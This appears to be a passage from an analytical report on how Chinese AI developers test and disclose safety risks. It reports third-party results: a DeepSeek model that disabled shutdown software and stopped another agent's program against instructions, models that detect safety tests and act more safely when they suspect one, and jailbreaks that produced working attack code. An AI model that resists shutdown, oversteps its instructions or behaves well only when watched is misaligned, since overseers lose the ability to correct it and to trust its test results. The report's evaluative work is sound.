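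Among the ethics cases, Alibaba's removal of ethnic tags is the clearest example of a company changing its own product. Tencent's WeChat acted more quickly when it restricted the face-swapping app ZAO in 2019, but ZAO belonged to another company and the restriction did Tencent little harm.

### Who handled the cases

Alibaba is the only company here with both an ethics case and a decision about a frontier model. It has not said who decided to remove the ethnic tags in 2020 or who decided to keep the strongest Qwen model closed in 2026. Even if different people made the two decisions, that would be weak evidence that Alibaba handles ethics and frontier models separately today, because the decisions were six years apart and concerned different products.

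Zhipu offers a better test because it described its procedure before the case arose. Its ethics committee is supposed to approve every model before launch, so on paper the same body that checks for discrimination could also have stopped GLM-5.3. Accounts of the release describe filters, security partners and benchmarks but don't mention the committee. Perhaps the committee approved the delay and Zhipu saw no reason to mention it, which would be good evidence of a single compliance function. Or security engineers and senior managers may have made the decision themselves and left the committee to approve it formally, which would be good evidence against one.

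The government's interests also differed between the surveillance cases and the GLM case. Chinese police wanted facial recognition, whereas officials welcomed GLM-5.3's ability but also had an interest in keeping it away from people who might attack Chinese networks. If companies now seem more careful about hacking than they were about ethnicity detection, the government's interests may explain this more than any difference between ethics committees and safety teams.

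The cases are also a biased sample. The surveillance cases became public because American officials and journalists looked for them, and the GLM case because Zhipu announced it. There would be no public record if an ethics committee quietly rejected a police contract, or if a company discovered a dangerous ability and released the model without comment, so nobody can calculate from these cases how often either happens. The older cases also took place before the law required ethics committees, so Megvii's failure to show any results by 2021 is poor evidence of how a committee behaves under the 2026 Measures.

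## Outside counts, grades and tests

Outsiders have also tried counting published safety results and grading developers, because a few public disputes can't show how often companies test their models. In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reported that nine leading Chinese developers had published a safety result for only 3.6% of their releases since 2021. A panel of experts has given three of those developers a D- or an F. Chinese and American testers have both found that Chinese models will help write attack code. Favourable test results also need some caution, because several of the models can detect when they are being tested for safety.

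### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It looked for published safety results that it could match to a specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, adds that SemiAnalysis counted results on harmful answers, evasion of safeguards, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities.

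| Group | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| of which at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| of which after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| of which timing unclear | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Left over | 13 | 1.5% |

Neither article explains the remaining 13. Perhaps the developers published safety information too general to match to one version, or described their tests without giving results. Even if all 13 had been proper results, the share would rise only to 5.1%. Even if the six with unclear timing had all appeared by launch, the share published by launch would be only 1.8%.

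The late results came a median of 42 days after launch, and the slowest took 349 days. Users can still benefit from a warning six weeks after launch, but the developer can't take back an open-weight model that people have already copied.

SemiAnalysis's counting method probably makes the figure look worse than another method would. The total averages about 95 releases per company, or roughly 17 a year, so it almost certainly includes minor updates and different sizes of the same model. A developer might test its largest version thoroughly and publish nothing on the smaller ones.

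As an illustration, if every model family had five releases and each of the 31 results came from a different family, 18% of the roughly 171 families would have a published result. That is five times the headline figure, but most families would still have none.

The age of the sample is a less convincing explanation for the missing results. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are recent, but 93% of their releases also had no published result. SecurityLab calls this the most noticeable gap, although the gap for all models is slightly larger.

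Companies may also have tested models without telling the public. Chatbots have to pass the internet regulator's filing tests before launch, so many of the 813 must have gone through some kind of check. The count covers only published test results, and no Chinese rule described so far required companies to publish them. SecurityLab's headline that China has thrown out its safety rules therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

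The reported totals aren't broken down by company, so they can't show whether companies that signed the AIIA Commitments publish more than those that did not. Six of the nine signed under their own names, and ByteDance's cloud subsidiary Volcano Engine also signed. Moonshot and StepFun did not. With only two non-signatories, the comparison would be unreliable even with separate totals. A better test would compare each signatory's record before and after December 2024.

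The low figure also does not prove that the signatories broke their pledge, because a company can disclose its safety measures without publishing a test score for each version.

The content of the results is more worrying than their number. Of the nine results available by launch, four covered behavioural safety. Only three documents covered a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm. SecurityLab reports that GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of this kind, although its model card has no results for its safeguards.

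The kinds of result that SecurityLab lists do not include bias, so a company that had published a careful test for discrimination and nothing else might be among the 813.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies rather than models. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent each company 35 questions. Zhipu answered them, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not.

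Seven outside experts then graded the evidence from A to F. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who leads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each expert graded only the domains they had expertise in and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Each domain's grade was the average of the experts' marks, and the overall grade was the average of the six domain grades.

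The table includes Anthropic, which came first, for comparison.

| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall, July 2026 | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
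| Overall, December 2025 | D | D- | D | C+ |

The risk assessment category covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside checks on those tests. The current harms category covers benchmark scores, privacy, safety incidents and military use. The existential safety category covers a company's plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and no company scored above D+ in that category.

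Some differences are lost in the letter grades. A D- is worth 0.7 points, and the institute evidently gives an F for any average below that. Converting Zhipu's six letters back into points gives an average of 0.57, well below its actual score of 0.88. The institute must have averaged the marks before rounding them, so some reviewers gave Zhipu a passing mark in a domain where its final letter is F. The 0.01 difference between Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful.

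### What improved, and what the grades miss

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute thought that recent steps by some companies in the lower group could narrow the gap with the leaders by the next edition. The group included all three Chinese companies, xAI and Meta. Only Meta's grade then rose. Zhipu fell from D to D-, DeepSeek fell from D to F, and Alibaba Cloud's grade did not change.

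The reviewers still praised Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud on some points in July. They considered Zhipu more transparent than the other Chinese companies and credited it with some ability to respond to incidents and to guard against threats from models used internally. Alibaba Cloud did better on benchmarks than they expected and was more open about its models' tendency to misbehave. The reviewers also thought Alibaba responded properly when one of its systems acted without permission. Both companies gained a little in the frameworks domain for having dedicated safety teams.

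Some of the decline may come from changes to the Index, which added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. But every company faced the same changes, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their grades. DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks is now out of date, because the company published its policy on severe risks six months after the Index stopped collecting evidence.

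The most serious objection is that the institute relies mainly on public documents and can't verify what companies report. It admits that it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice, so a company that runs excellent tests in private can get the same F as one that runs none.

The reviewers who graded Zhipu's governance found no clear governance structure there, but Zhipu's board had approved a report in March that described its ethics committee and its security committee. The reviewers may not have seen the report, or they may have read it and found its account of the committees inadequate.

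A related objection is that the indicators favor Western practices. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Other indicators measure whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or reported to a scheme run by the G7, a group of rich democracies. Chinese companies send ethics committee records to a ministry and show their models to the internet regulator, but the public sees little of either. Language could add to the disadvantage, because many documents about ethics review are in Chinese and an English-language search would miss them.

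The institute tried to correct for this. It gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain, and they concluded that regulation accounted for much of the credit the Chinese companies received. France's Mistral came last, so being based in Europe did not protect a company from a low grade. The objection is also weak for risk assessment. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework calls for tests of dangerous capabilities, so the practice is not exclusively foreign, and Chinese companies could be expected to know about it.

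All three Chinese companies did best on current harms, the domain that includes fairness and privacy, and got an F for risk assessment. This difference is partly due to what outsiders can see, though it is also consistent with companies taking ordinary safety more seriously than frontier safety. Outsiders can run a fairness benchmark on a public model without the company's help, but they usually learn about its internal tests for weapons risks only if the company publishes them.

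### CAICT's evaluations

CAICT can get closer access to the models because it works with the companies through the AIIA. Its benchmark came out seven months after one from the benchmarking group SuperCLUE. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who has followed both in his newsletter ChinAI, later judged CAICT's the best updated of three Chinese safety benchmarks.

The most revealing published results are for models that write computer code. CAICT tested 15 of them in 2025, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", a class below low risk. All three developers had signed the AIIA Commitments, and this outside test went further than anything they had disclosed in detail.

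CAICT's figures, as Concordia AI reports them, are not reassuring:

- People without expert skills got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- In 9.5% of outputs, the code could do real harm without any changes.
- Models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get round their safeguards.
- When testers asked models to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.

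These tests of cyber misuse deserve more attention than CAICT's general advice to companies. Their main weakness is that CAICT published most of the results without naming the models. A buyer can learn that two of the 15 models were high-risk, but not which two, and a company with a bad result faces little public pressure to fix its model.

CAICT also tests models for sensitive and harmful content. In a joint exercise with Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content security risk. Another Chinese reasoning model, which CAICT did not name, produced three times as much harmful content when testers tried to provoke it. The testers are close to the companies they test, as Ant and DeepSeek both signed the AIIA pledge.

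According to ChinAI, the 2026 evaluations again have five categories, but CAICT now sorts them by the part of the AI industry under test: models, development platforms, applications such as smartphone assistants, AI tools for security work, and infrastructure. Bias, political content and loss of control have no category of their own. One test measures how much coding an AI system does autonomously. That could be useful background for judging loss of control, though a system can write a great deal of code and still stop when told to.

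CAICT has published test results for AI agents from the second quarter of 2026, as ChinAI noted. Testing agents is sensible because they can run programs and use other people's accounts, so they can directly cause damage that a chatbot can't.

### The industry ministry's benchmark

The benchmark that MIIT began building in July 2026 comes closer to combining ethics with safety. The ministry-led National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre is in charge. Chen reports that the centre published a notice on a Monday inviting companies and experts to help build it, with applications due on Tuesday. If that meant the next day, the centre probably already had most of its partners in mind.

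The benchmark's six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Testers will use automated attacks and stress tests under human supervision, partly to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

One test will therefore cover both bias and content. Loss of control might come under "value alignment", but that phrase is as ambiguous as "controllable". It could mean that a model does what people intend, or that it expresses values the Party approves of. The six dimensions do not include weapons or cyberattacks.

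The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. China's safety standard for generative AI also lists 31 main risks, so the drafters may well have taken the list from there. If they did, the benchmark will mostly give companies a better way to test for harms the filing already covers, and it would add little on severe risks unless the partners include them.

Those partners matter because the centre wants the benchmark to support compliance across the industry. A company has good reason to adopt the same list internally if it helps write the test and then has to pass it.

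### American and Chinese tests of individual models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the version before the one Zhipu delayed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping an agent develop cyber exploits, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. But GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks and attempts to hijack an agent. CAISI also warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however strong.

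CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, so its comparisons with American models deserve some caution. The rest of its assessment is more believable because it praised GLM-5.2 and because CAICT, whose ministry has the opposite interest, had also found Chinese models too willing to help with attacks.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, has also tested for loss of control. It ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. The group used DeepSeek's public service and took no money or special access from the company, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

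The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. It did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one on blackmail.

The drop to 2% suggests that a simple instruction can prevent most of the problem, at least in this setting, but many customers would not think to add one. The 2026 ethics rules require ethics committees to check that users can interrupt a system's basic operations, so a committee would have good reason to ask DeepSeek's engineers about this result. The test was designed for a frontier risk, but it would also be useful evidence in an ordinary ethics review.

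### When a model recognises the test

Fangcun warned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to detect that it was in a test. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, had reported the same problem in several Chinese models that June. Neo Research used a version of an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional story where someone threatens its goals or continued operation.

| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness score |
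|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 60% |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 17% |

The scores come from The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier. The laboratory attributed the rise to a general improvement in the models' abilities, and DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so a low score does not show that a model is honest.

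A model could note that a story looks invented and still act as it would have anyway. The Next Web, however, treats the scores as a measure of both whether a model recognises a test and whether it behaves differently because of it.

Some evidence suggests that models act more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes tests of models controlling robots, examined models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of those where it did not. The other two open-weight models in the study also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

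Suspicion may not have caused that difference, because an obviously dangerous task could make a model more likely both to suspect a test and to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, then guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid and poured it. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes overall.

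If suspicion did cause the difference, a model with DeepSeek's two rates (24% unsafe behaviour when it suspects a test and 39% when it doesn't) would look safer in tests than in use. If it recognised 60% of its tests and never suspected one in real use, the test would record unsafe behaviour in 30% of cases (0.6 × 24% plus 0.4 × 39%). That result would understate the 39% that customers would experience, but it would still be useful.

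Testers can't correct every score this way, because recognition varies with the kind of test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness they measure. One of its questions is whether a model understands its situation or only reacts to the prompt's format.

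The Next Web argues that evaluation awareness undermines China's pre-launch safety tests. That seems right for tests of loss of control, where the worry is that a model behaves well only while it is being watched. The argument is less persuasive for the political questions in the filing, because a company also wants its chatbot to refuse those in everyday use and can add a filter that works whether or not the model recognizes the test. Evaluation awareness is therefore likely to undermine the frontier half of a combined test more than the content half.

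Some failures don't depend on recognition. Neo Research bypassed DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety training with a jailbreak that had been public for three years. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 resisted it.

### Where the measures agree

The strongest agreement is on cyber misuse. CAICT and CAISI answer to rival governments and tested different models, but both found safeguards that were too permissive. The count and the Index also agree that Chinese companies publish very little about dangerous capabilities, but both rely on the same kind of public document, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

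There is less agreement about which harms belong in a safety test.

| Measure | Bias or fairness | Harmful content | Cyber or biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis count | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as a dangerous capability |
| AI Safety Index | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly in a separate domain |
| CAICT, 2024 | Yes, under ethics | Yes | No heading | No heading |
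| CAICT, 2026 | No heading | No heading | Probably, for coding models | No heading |
| Ministry benchmark | Yes | Yes | No heading | Perhaps, under value alignment |

Only the Index clearly covers all four, but it is a foreign organisation's list, and the risk list test is about the list a company uses in its own work. The ministry's benchmark is the most likely to become a list that companies use this way, but it would pass the test only if the final 31 risks included severe harms as well as unfairness.

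The 31 results that SemiAnalysis found are better evidence of what companies have chosen to measure so far. Anyone with the documents could check whether any company had tested the same model for both discrimination and help with a weapon. Even one such report would show that a company had included both kinds of harm when choosing what to test.
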